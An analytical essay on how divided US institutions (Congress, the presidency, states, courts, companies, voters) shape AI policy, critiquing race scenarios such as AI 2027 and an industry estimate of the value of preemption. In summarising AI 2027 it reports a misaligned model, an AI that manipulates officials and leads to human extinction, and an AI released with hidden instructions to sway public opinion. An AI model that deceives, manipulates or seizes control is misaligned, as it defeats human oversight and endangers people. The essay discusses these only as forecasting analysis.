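# US domestic division and the future of AI

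## Who decides about AI in the United States

No single body makes policy on artificial intelligence in the United States. The president directs the federal agencies, which license chip exports, buy AI systems for the military and write technical standards. Congress passes laws and controls federal spending. Each of the fifty states has its own legislature, governor and attorney general. Courts rule on whether any of these officials have exceeded their powers, and voters can replace most of them. Private companies own the models and design the chips that policymakers are trying to influence.

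Much writing about AI and geopolitics treats the United States as one player. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal, who directs the digital policy program at the Council on Foreign Relations, reports that the United States had forty notable AI models in 2024 and China had fifteen. The American total mostly combines the models of competing companies. Segal is aware of this, and notes that American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, roughly 33 times the $3.3 billion or so that the federal government put into nondefense AI research in the 2025 fiscal year.

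Political scientists call a state a *unitary actor* when they model it as one decision-maker with a single set of goals. *Domestic fragmentation* means that a country's institutions, parties, regions, companies and voters each hold some power and have different goals, so no one of them settles policy. Forecasters and policy analysts disagree about whether American fragmentation changes the future of AI and, if it does, whether for better or worse.

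### Three models of government action

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, observed that most analysts explain foreign policy by reasoning backward from an act to a goal. For example, they infer why the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba from what the missiles could achieve there. Allison thought this shortcut was useful for many purposes, but objected that it hides the fact that a government is a collection of large organizations and political players. He set out three models and applied each to the American blockade of Cuba in 1962.

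Chip sales to China are a comparable case in AI. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

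- **Rational actor.** The nation has one set of goals, one list of options and one estimate of what follows from each option, and it picks the option that serves its goals best. An analyst using this model would explain the H200 decision by finding an American objective that the sales might serve, such as keeping Chinese firms dependent on American hardware.
- **Organizational process.** Government actions are the outputs of agencies that follow standing routines, each attending to its own narrow set of problems. Leaders can disturb these routines but cannot closely control them, so the best prediction of what a government will do tomorrow is what its organizations are doing today. It is then no surprise that the Commerce Department could both license chips for China and spend months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling, since licensing and enforcement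 run on separate routines.
- **Governmental politics.** What a government does comes out of bargaining among players with different aims and unequal power, and the outcome need not match what any of them wanted. On this model the important fact about the H200 decision is that it followed months of lobbying by Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who had cultivated a close relationship with Trump.

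Allison explained the difference with a game of chess. Someone who sees only the moves on a screen will assume one player is moving the pieces according to a plan. After several games, they might suspect a loose alliance of organizations, each moving its own pieces by routine. Or they might notice that a black rook's move loses black a knight and gains black nothing, but makes the rook the chief guardian of the palace. That pattern suggests several players who share control of the pieces and bargain over the moves.

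Bernstein's *Understanding Decisionmaking, U.S. Foreign Policy, and the Cuban Missile Crisis* reviewed the 1999 edition of the book that grew out of Allison's paper. He acknowledged the book's influence but argued that it did not explain the missile crisis or resolve some of the first edition's conceptual problems. Allison's models are also limited when applied to AI, because he wrote only about foreign affairs and the players in his bargaining games are inside the national government. The models therefore do not cover state actions, such as California passing an AI safety law.

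### Veto players

The models describe how a decision comes about, but they are less helpful for judging how far policy can move, which matters a great deal for AI law. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, approached this question through the *veto player*, a person or body whose consent is needed to change a policy. For an ordinary federal AI statute, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president, although two thirds of both chambers can override a presidential veto. Tsebelis argued that policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players rises, as their positions move further apart, and as each becomes more united internally.

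Suppose that the strictness of federal AI safety law runs from 0 to 10, and that current law stands at 3. The House, the Senate and the president each have a preferred point and accept any proposal that is closer to it than current law is. A House that prefers 8 accepts anything above 3. A Senate that prefers 6 accepts anything between 3 and 9. A president who prefers 4 accepts only proposals between 3 and 5, so any new law must fall in that range, however large the House majority is. If the president instead prefers 2, he accepts only proposals between 1 and 3, so no proposal satisfies all three and current law stays in place. Tsebelis calls the set of proposals that can defeat current policy its *winset*, and uses the size of that set to measure how open policy is to change.

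Party unity matters because a party that votes together gives its opponents no members to win over. Republicans have not been united on chips. Lau and colleagues report that Speaker Mike Johnson voiced support for adding chip restrictions to the annual defense bill, even though his own party's administration had approved chip sales to China.

Tsebelis declined to say whether stable policy is good. He reasoned that people who dislike current policy will want a system that can change it quickly, and people who like it will want the reverse. He did say that the capacity to act is necessary in one case, when doing nothing would make things worse than they were before. Whether AI is such a case is open to argument, but AI systems clearly can become more capable while a deadlock keeps the law that covers them the same. Tsebelis also argued that in presidential systems, stable policy tends to make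 the regime itself less stable.

### Fragmentation, polarization and federalism

Fragmentation is easy to confuse with polarization and federalism. Polarization is the distance and hostility between the two parties and their voters. Federalism is the constitutional division of power between a national government and states or provinces. The United States has all three, but a country can have any one without the others.

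Polarization, federalism and fragmentation can occur separately. Britain can be deeply polarized and still have a government that passes the laws it wants, because a single party with a parliamentary majority is the only veto player, by Tsebelis's definition. Mexico was formally federal for most of the twentieth century, but one party held the presidency, the congress and nearly all the governorships. A coalition of moderate parties in a country without states is fragmented, because each partner can block changes, but it is neither polarized nor federal.

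Each of the three also affects AI policy in its own way. Polarization moves the president further from a Congress controlled by the other party, which shrinks the range of laws both would accept. It explains little about the chip dispute, where members of both parties want tighter controls than the Commerce Department has applied. Federalism adds lawmakers, since states can pass their own laws while the veto players in Washington are deadlocked, though they cannot veto a federal statute.

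### The November 2026 elections

In the midterm elections of November 3, 2026, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress starting in January 2027, while Donald Trump, a Republican, remains president for two more years. This is called *divided government*, when one party holds the presidency and another controls at least one chamber of Congress.

Democrats will hold at least 260 House seats to the Republicans' 173, with two Louisiana seats going to runoffs on December 12. The 260th came on December 3, when the Associated Press called Minnesota's 1st district by 317 votes after a recount (Commander, 2026, *Democrats flip House seat, expand largest majority in over 30 years*). Democrats last won a larger majority in 1990, when they took 267 seats (Yoon, 2026, *Democrats win 260th House seat with another upset victory*). The Senate will stand at 56–44.

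A majority of this size is still far too small to legislate alone. Most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to end a filibuster, in which a minority prevents a vote by keeping debate open. Overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if all members vote.

| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 260 | 42 to spare |
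| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 short |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 260 | 30 short |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 short |

Wins in both Louisiana runoffs would cut the House shortfall to 28. On the current count, an override needs about one in six House Republicans and one in four Senate Republicans, so the Senate is the harder chamber. The president also needs votes from the other party: even if every Republican supports a bill he wants, it needs 45 Democratic votes in the House and 16 in the Senate to get past a filibuster. Any AI law enacted in 2027 or 2028 will therefore almost certainly have votes from both parties, perhaps as part of a larger bill that both want to pass. Lawmakers are already trying to put chip export controls into the defense bill for that reason.

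The states also moved toward Democrats. Before the election, Republicans held 26 governorships and Democrats held 24, according to Rutgers' *Fast Facts About America's Governors*. Democrats flipped six and will hold 30. Republicans had also controlled 28 state legislatures and Democrats 18. In mid-November, with some ballots still uncounted, NHPR's *Midterm voters ended the long-running GOP dominance in state legislatures* (2026) reported that Democrats would likely control 24 and Republicans 22.

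Democrats will probably have full control, meaning the governorship and both legislative chambers, in 22 states and Republicans in 17, with 10 divided. Nebraska is not counted because it has a single chamber. The six states new to full Democratic control are Arizona, Michigan, Minnesota, Nevada, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. Republicans lost full control in Georgia, Iowa, New Hampshire, Ohio and Texas. Attorney general offices also changed hands in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas. *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a briefing for corporate clients by the law firm WilmerHale, puts the resulting number of Democratic attorneys general at 29.

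### What each can do alone

A president who cannot pass a law can still act without a vote in Congress by using the powers that earlier Congresses gave the agencies. On November 16 the Commerce Department issued an interim rule aimed at Chinese developers who rent restricted chips through data centers abroad. A week later it put Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies on the Entity List, which restricts what American technology a foreign firm can buy. The president also has power over AI companies through military purchasing. The Pentagon designated Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply chain risk during a dispute over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. Segal reads this as an apparent attempt to punish the company and intimidate others.

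A president can influence companies without using formal power. Huang resigned from Nvidia on November 12 during a scandal, and the board said it did not intend to bring him back. It reinstated him after Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, according to Lau and colleagues.

Congress can also act without the president, though mostly to stop or expose things. The new majorities will be able to block his bills, reject his appointees and investigate his administration, according to Boston 25 News' *The Latest* (2026). WilmerHale expects hearings on chip licensing, on the military's use of AI and on how *frontier developers* (the companies that train the most capable AI models) test their systems before release. Congress is itself fragmented. Some incoming committee leaders lobbied against the idea of a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions, much as the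 organizational process model would predict. Only the Senate can consent to treaties, which takes two thirds of the senators present.

States can pass laws without Congress or the president, and the president cannot veto them. Lubin (2026) makes this point about state legislation generally in *One big midterm result was overlooked by many*. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. State attorneys general can also apply existing consumer protection and privacy statutes to AI companies. The main threats to state power are the courts and *preemption*, in which federal law displaces state law. Floor preemption sets a federal minimum and displaces only weaker state laws, while ceiling preemption sets a federal maximum and bars states from requiring more. To enact either kind, Congress must meet the vote thresholds above.

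Companies can't formally veto any of this, but policy often depends on what they choose to do. Export licenses, for example, allow sales but don't require them. None of the 880,000 chips approved for China had shipped as of May, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments there.

Voters act more slowly, through elections and *backlash*, which here means organized opposition to AI, its companies or its data centers, not dislike reported in polls. Their influence on policy also depends on *salience*, which is how much an issue affects people's votes, regardless of their position on it. More than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice.

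### Four views of what division does

Race scenarios, which are narrative forecasts about competition between the United States and China for the lead in AI, mostly treat the United States as a single actor and leave its internal division in the background. A second view is that the division is real and harmful because rival authorities slow American AI down while China presses ahead. Others see it as a safeguard because it keeps any one person, party or company from deciding alone how the country uses a very powerful technology. The most pessimistic view is that a divided system will fail under the strain of advanced AI and give way to disorder or one-man rule.

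## Scenarios that treat the United States as one actor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published in April 2025, is the best-known race scenario. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, could build *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best humans at every mental task, while a Chinese rival, DeepCent, follows a few months behind. The AI Futures Project team reports on the scenario's website that it drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis as a game, and on comments from more than 100 people.

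In the story, a small group of executives and officials makes most of the choices that affect AI development and acts for the country as a whole, even though there is also a president, a Congress, an angry public and an election.

### Why leave politics out

A scenario can reasonably treat the United States as one actor if Americans' disagreements about AI make little difference during the short period when AI advances fastest.

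One reason to think so is that AI in the story advances much faster than Congress can legislate. By September 2027, AI systems do most of OpenBrain's research, and the company makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress (improvements in how it trains models) every week. If Congress took three months to pass a law, which would be quick for a major statute, OpenBrain would make about thirteen years of progress in the meantime, and a law written in September would apply to very different AI by December.

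Secrecy makes this worse, because legislators can't regulate what they don't know about. In January 2027 OpenBrain decides not to release Agent-2, its newest model. Only 200 of its researchers and 50 federal officials know what the model can do, although Chinese spies inside the company also learn about it before any senator does. All 50 officials work for the executive branch, at the White House, the Defense and Energy departments, the AI Safety Institute and the federal cybersecurity agency.

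The president also controls many of the tools that matter in a security crisis. When China steals Agent-2 in February, he orders retaliatory cyberattacks on DeepCent, which don't require a vote in Congress. A different president might well do the same, since politicians in both parties see China as a rival. In the story's 2028 campaign, every candidate promises some combination of beating China and staying safe.

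The last reason is that each political event with two possible outcomes doubles the number of scenarios a forecaster has to write. Five such events turn one scenario into 32, and many of those would differ in ways that don't affect AI.

These reasons support each other. If AI goes from human-level research ability to superintelligence within a year, mostly in secret, at a company that answers mainly to the president, someone who knows what the president and the company want can predict most of what follows. The argument is reasonable if its premises hold.

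### Politics in AI 2027

The first sign of public opposition comes in late 2026, when 10,000 people protest against AI in Washington. The protest has no consequences in the story, and the chapter doesn't mention that year's midterm elections.

In February 2027 OpenBrain shows Agent-2 to the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the AI Safety Institute. The company wants to stay on good terms with the executive branch, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as "basically the only actor that can stop them". In a note, they explain why Congress and the courts can't: "Too slow, too divided and/or deferential to POTUS, too out of the loop."

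In AI 2027, the United States behaves like a unitary actor because Congress is too divided to act, which leaves the president as the only official who can. This fits Tsebelis's account of veto players, in which deadlock keeps current law in place. In the scenario, current law lets OpenBrain continue its work.

In a rare mention of the states, the same note lists preempting state legislation among the favors the White House could do for OpenBrain, although preemption ordinarily requires an act of Congress.

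The president is not very independent. After the February briefing, AI rises from fifth to second on his administration's list of priorities, and a staffer drafts a memo with options that go as far as nationalizing OpenBrain. He defers to advisers from the tech industry, who argue that nationalization would destroy a valuable company, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defense contract.

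In July, rival American companies that have fallen behind push for immediate regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but OpenBrain has enough support from the president to prevent it. The company then announces that it has achieved *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do, and releases a cheaper version of its latest model. Among the public, 25% approve of OpenBrain, 60% disapprove and 15% are unsure.

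White House officials know this but believe that slowing down would mean a catastrophic loss to China. In August they offer job training programs and unemployment insurance, point to the booming stock market, and then concentrate on winning the race. Public anger therefore affects federal spending but not the pace of AI development.

The White House also draws up a plan in case the American lead shrinks. It would use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to take the data centers of trailing AI companies and give them to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power would rise from 20% to 50%, compared with DeepCent's 10%. According to a note, the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the other companies' chief executives resisted.

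Domestic politics is most intense in October. A whistleblower gives the *New York Times* a memo warning that Agent-4, OpenBrain's most advanced model, may be *misaligned*, meaning it has goals its developers did not intend. Congress subpoenas administration officials, OpenBrain executives and the staff who study the model's goals. Many legislators, especially in the opposition party, call stopping AI their top priority, and 20% of Americans name AI as the country's most important problem.

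No bill to limit AI follows. The administration instead amends OpenBrain's defense contract to create an Oversight Committee of company and government representatives. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but drops the idea after employees protest.

### The two endings

The story splits when the committee votes on whether to keep using Agent-4 inside the company.

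| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Committee vote | 6–4 to continue | 6–4 to slow down |
| Congress | Leading members take advice from OpenBrain's AI | Passes relief payments for displaced workers |
| Public | Mostly favors talks with China, which the president rejects | Helps push the committee to slow down |
| 2028 election | Goes unmentioned | The vice president wins easily |
| Who is in control by 2030 | Misaligned AI, which kills almost everyone | A small committee, through AI that obeys it |

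If the same ten people vote in both endings, two of them changing their minds makes the difference between human extinction and widespread prosperity. This is hard to reconcile with treating the country as a unitary actor, and is closer to what Allison calls governmental politics, on a very small scale.

Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the committee's vote to slow down to "immense public pressure" and the members' own fears of misalignment. But the leak and the backlash happen before the two endings diverge, so the committee faces them in both. Public pressure may have been necessary for the slowdown, but it can't explain why the committee votes differently in the two endings. They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for the most likely way humans could stay in control from the same starting point, so they were not presenting the two votes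 as equally likely.

In the race ending, the AI wins over the people who might have disagreed, so the United States comes closest to being a single actor while humans are losing control of the country. By December 2027, senior officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress can all consult Agent-5, the successor to Agent-4. It trades favors among them and steers their decisions, and politics becomes friendlier and less partisan.

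Politics has more influence in the slowdown ending. The president uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the AGI projects of the five trailing companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. He can do this because the companies' leaders accept token payments and don't sue. In return, they and many of their staff join OpenBrain under a new governance structure. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten tech executives and five to ten government officials, including the president.

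The committee then has to decide who may use superhuman campaign advice in the 2028 election. Its members support different candidates, and a monitoring agreement lets each of them see what the others ask the AI. They give both major parties the same access. Some members act on principle, but the committee also fears whistleblowers and expects Congress, the courts and the public to react badly if it picks the next president. Congress and the courts never have to act, because the committee anticipates their reaction.

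The vice president trails badly in March. In May the government releases a superhuman AI to the public, with undisclosed instructions to improve how people feel about AI. The vice president recovers over the summer, after the government also releases more information and makes a deal with China. When voters ask who controls the AI systems, his opponent argues that Congress should control them. The vice president replies that Congress would be too slow, and most voters accept this.

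By election day superintelligence exists and the agreement with China is in force, so the vote mainly decides who inherits the arrangement. The story doesn't explore what the opponent would have done with it. Both sides call the agreement a treaty and start carrying it out within a month, but the story doesn't describe a Senate vote. A president can make some international agreements without the Senate, but not a formal treaty.

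### Absent politics and ineffective politics

*AI 2027* includes some American political events and pressures, but they have almost no effect on AI development. These are the Washington protest, the rival companies' lobbying, OpenBrain's approval rating and the subpoenas. The scenario leaves out the 2026 midterms, a role for state governments, any court ruling on OpenBrain and a Senate vote on the agreement with China.

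The two kinds of omission call for different criticisms. Someone who thinks the states matter can point out that the story leaves out their lawmaking powers. But the story does include public opinion, and a very unpopular company keeps going anyway. A critic who thinks public opinion matters therefore needs evidence that public hostility leads to limits on AI, and not just to spending on displaced workers.

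Politics does affect events in a few places. Employees save OpenBrain's chief executive, rival executives make the consolidation possible, and public pressure contributes to the slowdown. All of these work through OpenBrain, its competitors or the White House, the parts of American society the scenario covers in most detail. A version that covered Congress in equal detail might have given legislators a larger role.

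### Other scenarios

The AI Futures Project has since changed one of the assumptions that most favored a single American actor. In *AI 2027*, other American companies are three to nine months behind OpenBrain. In the project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), Veld gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each only one month behind. A LessWrong commenter praised the newer scenario for exploring the assumptions that Agent-4 resists and that the US government acts competently.

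The new premise divides American industry among close competitors, which is more realistic than one dominant company, but it doesn't by itself divide the government. Assuming a competent government also leaves out much of the problem of domestic division, since a government can have capable officials in every agency and still fail to agree on a policy.

*Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner, is an earlier and influential version of the race argument. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the federal government would bring leading AI companies into a national project similar to the Manhattan Project. His main uncertainty about Washington was when it would start to take AI seriously. He compared the change he expected to early 2020, when Congress began spending trillions of dollars on COVID within weeks. In his account, Congress is mainly a source of money,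 and he does not consider separate scenarios for which party is in control.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, builds on an analogy with nuclear deterrence. It argues that if one country tried to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the attempt with cyberattacks or even strikes on data centers, and that this gives each country a reason to hold back. The important variables are what rivals can detect, what they can damage and how far they will escalate. The paper treats political stability as something a country needs to compete, but not as a factor in whether the United States holds back.

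A unitary model works well for one half of this theory, because China could damage an American data center regardless of what Congress thinks. But deterrence also requires the threatened country to stop, which in the United States means someone must be able to stop several competing companies at once. Whether the president could do that without a new law is a question about domestic politics.

*How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (2025), from the think tank RAND, covers a wider range of outcomes. Its eight scenarios differ mainly in which countries or groups gain power from AGI and in how centralized AGI development is. Centralization is closer to fragmentation than anything in the other works because it concerns how many organizations can build AGI, but that is different from how many officials must agree before a government can act.

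The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, wrote five scenarios in *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025). They differ in how far AI advances and in whether companies, competing governments or international cooperation shapes its progress. American politics is not one of the things that vary between them.

### Do the premises hold?

The argument from speed depends on how fast AI improves once it starts to automate research. In *AI 2027*, models go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at everything in about a year. Kokotajlo and colleagues think this could plausibly take anywhere from a fifth as long to five times as long. If it took a fifth as long, it would be over in about ten weeks and Congress would have little chance to respond. If it took five times as long, starting in January 2027, it would span a presidential election and two congressional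 elections, and the case for leaving out elections would be much weaker. The AI Futures Project also clarified in November 2025 that 2027 had been its single most likely year for AGI, and that its median forecasts were somewhat later.

Congress can also act before the fast period begins. In June 2026, a bipartisan group of House members released a 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. The draft would have required large frontier developers to write and carry out plans for managing risks before releasing new models, and to report critical safety incidents to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It would also have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years.

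The draft is still far from becoming law, and the vote thresholds for passing a law are high. But it shows that legislators can write rules before they know exactly which systems the rules will cover. Legislatures are slow mostly in passing new laws, and that delay matters much less once a law is in force. A reporting duty already in force in September 2027 would apply to Agent-4 without a new law that month.

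Secrecy is a stronger premise, but it doesn't last in the story. A whistleblower exposes Agent-4 about a month after it appears, and Congress responds at once. Even so, the public learns of the danger very late. The House draft would have helped only in part, because it sent incident reports to an executive branch agency. Congress would still have had to rely on the administration to share what it knew, or use subpoenas to get the information.

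The AI Futures Project itself warns in its summary that secrecy will probably keep the public from knowing about the most capable AI systems, which will leave little oversight of decisions made by a few company leaders and officials. Its scenario concentrates power in the executive branch because the group expects that to happen, but the group says it doesn't recommend many of the choices the characters make.

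The premise about executive control is strongest for cyberattacks, intelligence and negotiations with China. It is weaker inside the United States, where the president needs the cooperation of private owners. The story's consolidation of AI companies depends on five chief executives agreeing not to sue. If even one sued, the timeline of the slowdown ending could change, and a delay of a few months is enough for the United States to lose its lead over DeepCent.

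A scenario in which a president could use AI to entrench his power also has to account for who the president is. An appendix to *AI 2027* describes how a president could do this by claiming command of military AI systems. It also describes safeguards, such as training AI systems to follow the law and letting many people monitor how officials use them. Some presidents would be more likely than others to accept those safeguards.

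Of these scenarios' premises, hostility to China is the easiest to overstate. Politicians who agree that China is a rival can still disagree about whether to try to stay ahead of it, cut off its chips, sell it chips or negotiate with it. For example, members of both parties have opposed the Trump administration's chip sales to China. Even in *AI 2027*, the American public mostly supports negotiating with China in November 2027, while the president chooses to keep racing. When the two countries reach an agreement in the slowdown ending, Americans celebrate it.

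The remaining reason to treat the United States as one actor is to keep the model simple. Leaving out a variable is harmless if changing it wouldn't change the answer, so whether American politics can be left out depends on the question. Someone estimating how quickly AI could speed up research, or studying whether China could steal a model, can probably leave out Congress. But Kokotajlo and colleagues also ask whether the United States would slow down after a warning, and in their scenario two votes on a committee decide this. The White House created that committee by amending a contract, and a different president or a Congress able to pass a law might have given the decision to someone else.

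## The view that internal division costs the United States its lead

In *AI 2027*, the American lead over China is at risk when Chinese spies steal a model or when OpenBrain's overseers decide to slow down. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress and the technology industry worry that fifty states writing their own AI laws could hold American companies back while Chinese companies catch up.

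Trump made this argument in a December 2025 executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He wrote that American companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win a race for AI supremacy, and that state laws subject them to a patchwork of 50 different sets of rules. He wanted a "minimally burdensome national standard" instead. A month earlier, he had warned that without a single federal standard "China will easily catch us in the AI race", according to CFO Dive.

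Senator Ted Cruz of Texas chairs the Senate Commerce Committee until Democrats take over in January. In *Will AI's Future be American?*, he credits American dominance of the internet to a decision in the 1990s to regulate it lightly and preempt state taxes. He considers most state AI laws redundant because criminal, contract and consumer protection laws already apply to AI.

The main industry groups making this argument are the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group that lobbies for Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, and Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. When Leading the Future launched, its leaders told reporters that a "vast force" wanted to slow AI down and create a patchwork of regulation (Fortune, 2025). The committee promised to oppose politicians whose policies would help China gain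 superiority in AI.

### From state laws to a smaller lead

The argument is that differing state laws raise compliance costs, which leads companies to deploy AI and invest in it more slowly, and that this slowdown shrinks the American lead.

In CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025), the group's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, in 40 states. But the number of laws is a poor measure of their cost. The Transparency Coalition, a nonprofit that favors regulation, counted just over 70 new AI laws that year and found that deepfakes and chatbot safety were the most pressing subjects. A company that makes accounting software can ignore most laws on those subjects. To measure the cost of fragmentation, an economist would have to compare what a company spends on following several states'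 laws with what it would spend on following one national law of similar strictness.

The best evidence that a state AI law can be expensive comes from Colorado, which passed a broad law against algorithmic discrimination in 2024, then delayed it after businesses and local governments complained about compliance costs, according to MeriTalk. In May 2026 the governor signed a milder replacement that relies on notices to consumers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). However, the cost came from the law's requirements, and would have been just as high if the other 49 states had passed the same law. Colorado also fixed the problem itself, although it was facing lawsuits from Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department.

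Conflicting requirements are a better example of the problems a patchwork of laws can cause. Matt Schruers, CCIA's president, said at a conference on December 1 that some online safety laws require companies to verify users' ages while also restricting the personal information they could use to do it (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A company can't avoid such a conflict by following the strictest rule everywhere.

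CCIA gives three reasons why such costs would slow deployment:

- Software vendors spend time on state-specific features and contract terms that they could have spent improving their products.
- Each state becomes a smaller market of its own, so developers have less reason to build AI tools and employers have less reason to train workers to use them.
- A single state that lets individuals sue over AI can scare off developers or their insurers, and a product might then disappear from that state or from the whole country.

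These mechanisms are plausible, but CCIA illustrates them with hypothetical cases, such as a firm having to certify one model for California and another for New York. Better evidence would be a list of products companies withheld from particular states, or a comparison of how quickly businesses adopted AI in states with and without these laws.

Cruz's evidence on investment comes from Europe. In remarks published in the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that the American and EU economies were about the same size in 1993 and that the American economy is now more than 50% larger. He attributed the gap to technology and to shale oil and gas, and blamed heavy regulation for Europe's lack of major tech companies. Europe differs from the United States in many other ways, including how easily startups can raise money. The comparison is also more relevant to strict regulation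 than to divided regulation. The EU writes many of its technology rules centrally so that companies don't face 27 national versions. If Cruz is right about Europe, a single set of rules can do a lot of damage.

California leads the states in AI regulation and also has the country's largest technology economy, as Biometric Update's *Senator Cruz faces obstacles in bid to preempt state AI standards* points out. This counts against the investment argument, but not conclusively, because the industry grew up there long before the AI laws, and a company that moved to Texas would generally still have to follow California's rules to sell to Californians.

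Whether slower deployment would shrink the lead over China depends on how the lead is defined. If it means having the most capable models, state laws matter only if they delay training or releases, or reduce the revenue that funds them. If it means using AI throughout the economy, the compliance costs of ordinary businesses matter much more. Cruz seems to have both in mind, since he cites a Chinese plan to embed AI in 90% of the country's economy by 2030. In either case, the argument needs an estimate of how much state laws delay American companies, compared with how much Chinese companies are delayed by their own government's rules and American limits on chip exports. CCIA has published an estimate of preemption's value, but it measures savings to the federal budget.

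### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

In an estimate published in November 2025, Wagener calculated that preempting state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 through 2035, with $39 billion saved on contracts and $561 billion in extra tax revenue. Congress was then considering adding preemption to the annual defense bill.

Wagener's estimate of the contract savings starts with the roughly $1.3 trillion that the government would spend over ten years on professional services, such as consulting and accounting. He used a figure from CCIA's own research that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive, and he assumed that preemption would increase adoption by 20%. Multiplying the two gives a 3% rise in productivity, and 3% of $1.3 trillion is $39 billion. The estimate also assumes that contractors pass on the whole gain in lower prices.

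To estimate the tax revenue, he used a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035 (Arnon 2025, *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*). That comes to $659 billion in 2035. Federal revenue averages 17.3% of GDP, so the government would collect an extra $114 billion that year. Adding the smaller gains from earlier years gives about $3.2 trillion in extra GDP over the decade and $561 billion in revenue.

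Arnon's 1.5% is the difference between an economy with AI and one without it, but Wagener treats it as the effect of preemption. His figure is therefore correct only if AI would add nothing to American GDP for ten years unless Congress preempts state laws. Even CCIA, in its contract calculation, assumes that preemption increases adoption by only 20%.

The revenue estimate is proportional to the share of AI's economic gain that depends on preemption:

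| Share of the gain that depends on preemption | Extra federal revenue, 2026–2035 |
|---|---|
| 100% (CCIA's figure) | $561 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion |
| 5% | $28 billion |
| 0% | None |

With a share of 20%, similar to the assumption about contractors, the total savings would be about $151 billion, a quarter of CCIA's headline figure. Wagener gives reasons to expect the share to be above zero but no evidence of its size. The share could be negative if regulation makes people more willing to use AI. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge told S&P Global (2025) that a regulatory framework is critical to consumer trust, although she was arguing for a federal one.

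The estimate also looks too high compared with Arnon's budget figure. In a very preliminary analysis, his group found that AI as a whole could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion over the same ten years, less than CCIA expects from preemption alone.

The assumption that revenue stays at 17.3% of GDP is doubtful too. The federal government taxes wages more heavily than most investment income, so revenue could lag behind GDP if AI shifts income from workers to owners. Researchers at Yale found that a slow AI boost to growth would barely change federal revenue in 2030, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026). CCIA's table shows an extra $47 billion in revenue that year.

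Six months earlier, Wagener's first version, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), put the savings at up to $269 billion. That version assumed AI would add 0.4 percentage points a year to growth, but it counted the same $120 billion of extra GDP every year instead of letting the gains accumulate. In November he used a much lower growth rate, let the gains accumulate, and more than doubled the total. Both versions credit preemption with the entire gain from AI, so neither shows what preemption itself would be worth.

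### The cost of waiting

In *The Coming AI Backlash* (2026), McGuire, a senior fellow for China and emerging technologies at the Council on Foreign Relations, agrees that the United States needs to stay as far ahead of China as possible. But he thinks resisting regulation to do so is self-defeating.

McGuire starts from two studies that found AI capabilities doubling about every four months, a pace that would make the best models 250 times more capable by the 2028 election. By then, he expects job losses, dangerous misuse and government surveillance to affect many voters personally, and most voters are already wary of AI. He argues that the longer Washington waits to make serious policy, the more pressure will build and the more likely Congress will be to write a law in a hurry after a crisis. He fears that such a law would fail to protect Americans and be "devastating to U.S. competitiveness".

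A law can be both too weak and too harsh. For example, after a major AI-assisted cyberattack, Congress might require a federal license for every large model but give the licensing office no qualified staff. Companies would wait months for approval, and the office would still miss the dangerous models.

Some evidence suggests that pressure is building. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals ranging from mandatory kill switches to bans on superintelligence, and notes that voters in November approved more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. The ballot measures partly fit McGuire's prediction, since limits on construction can slow companies without making any model safer.

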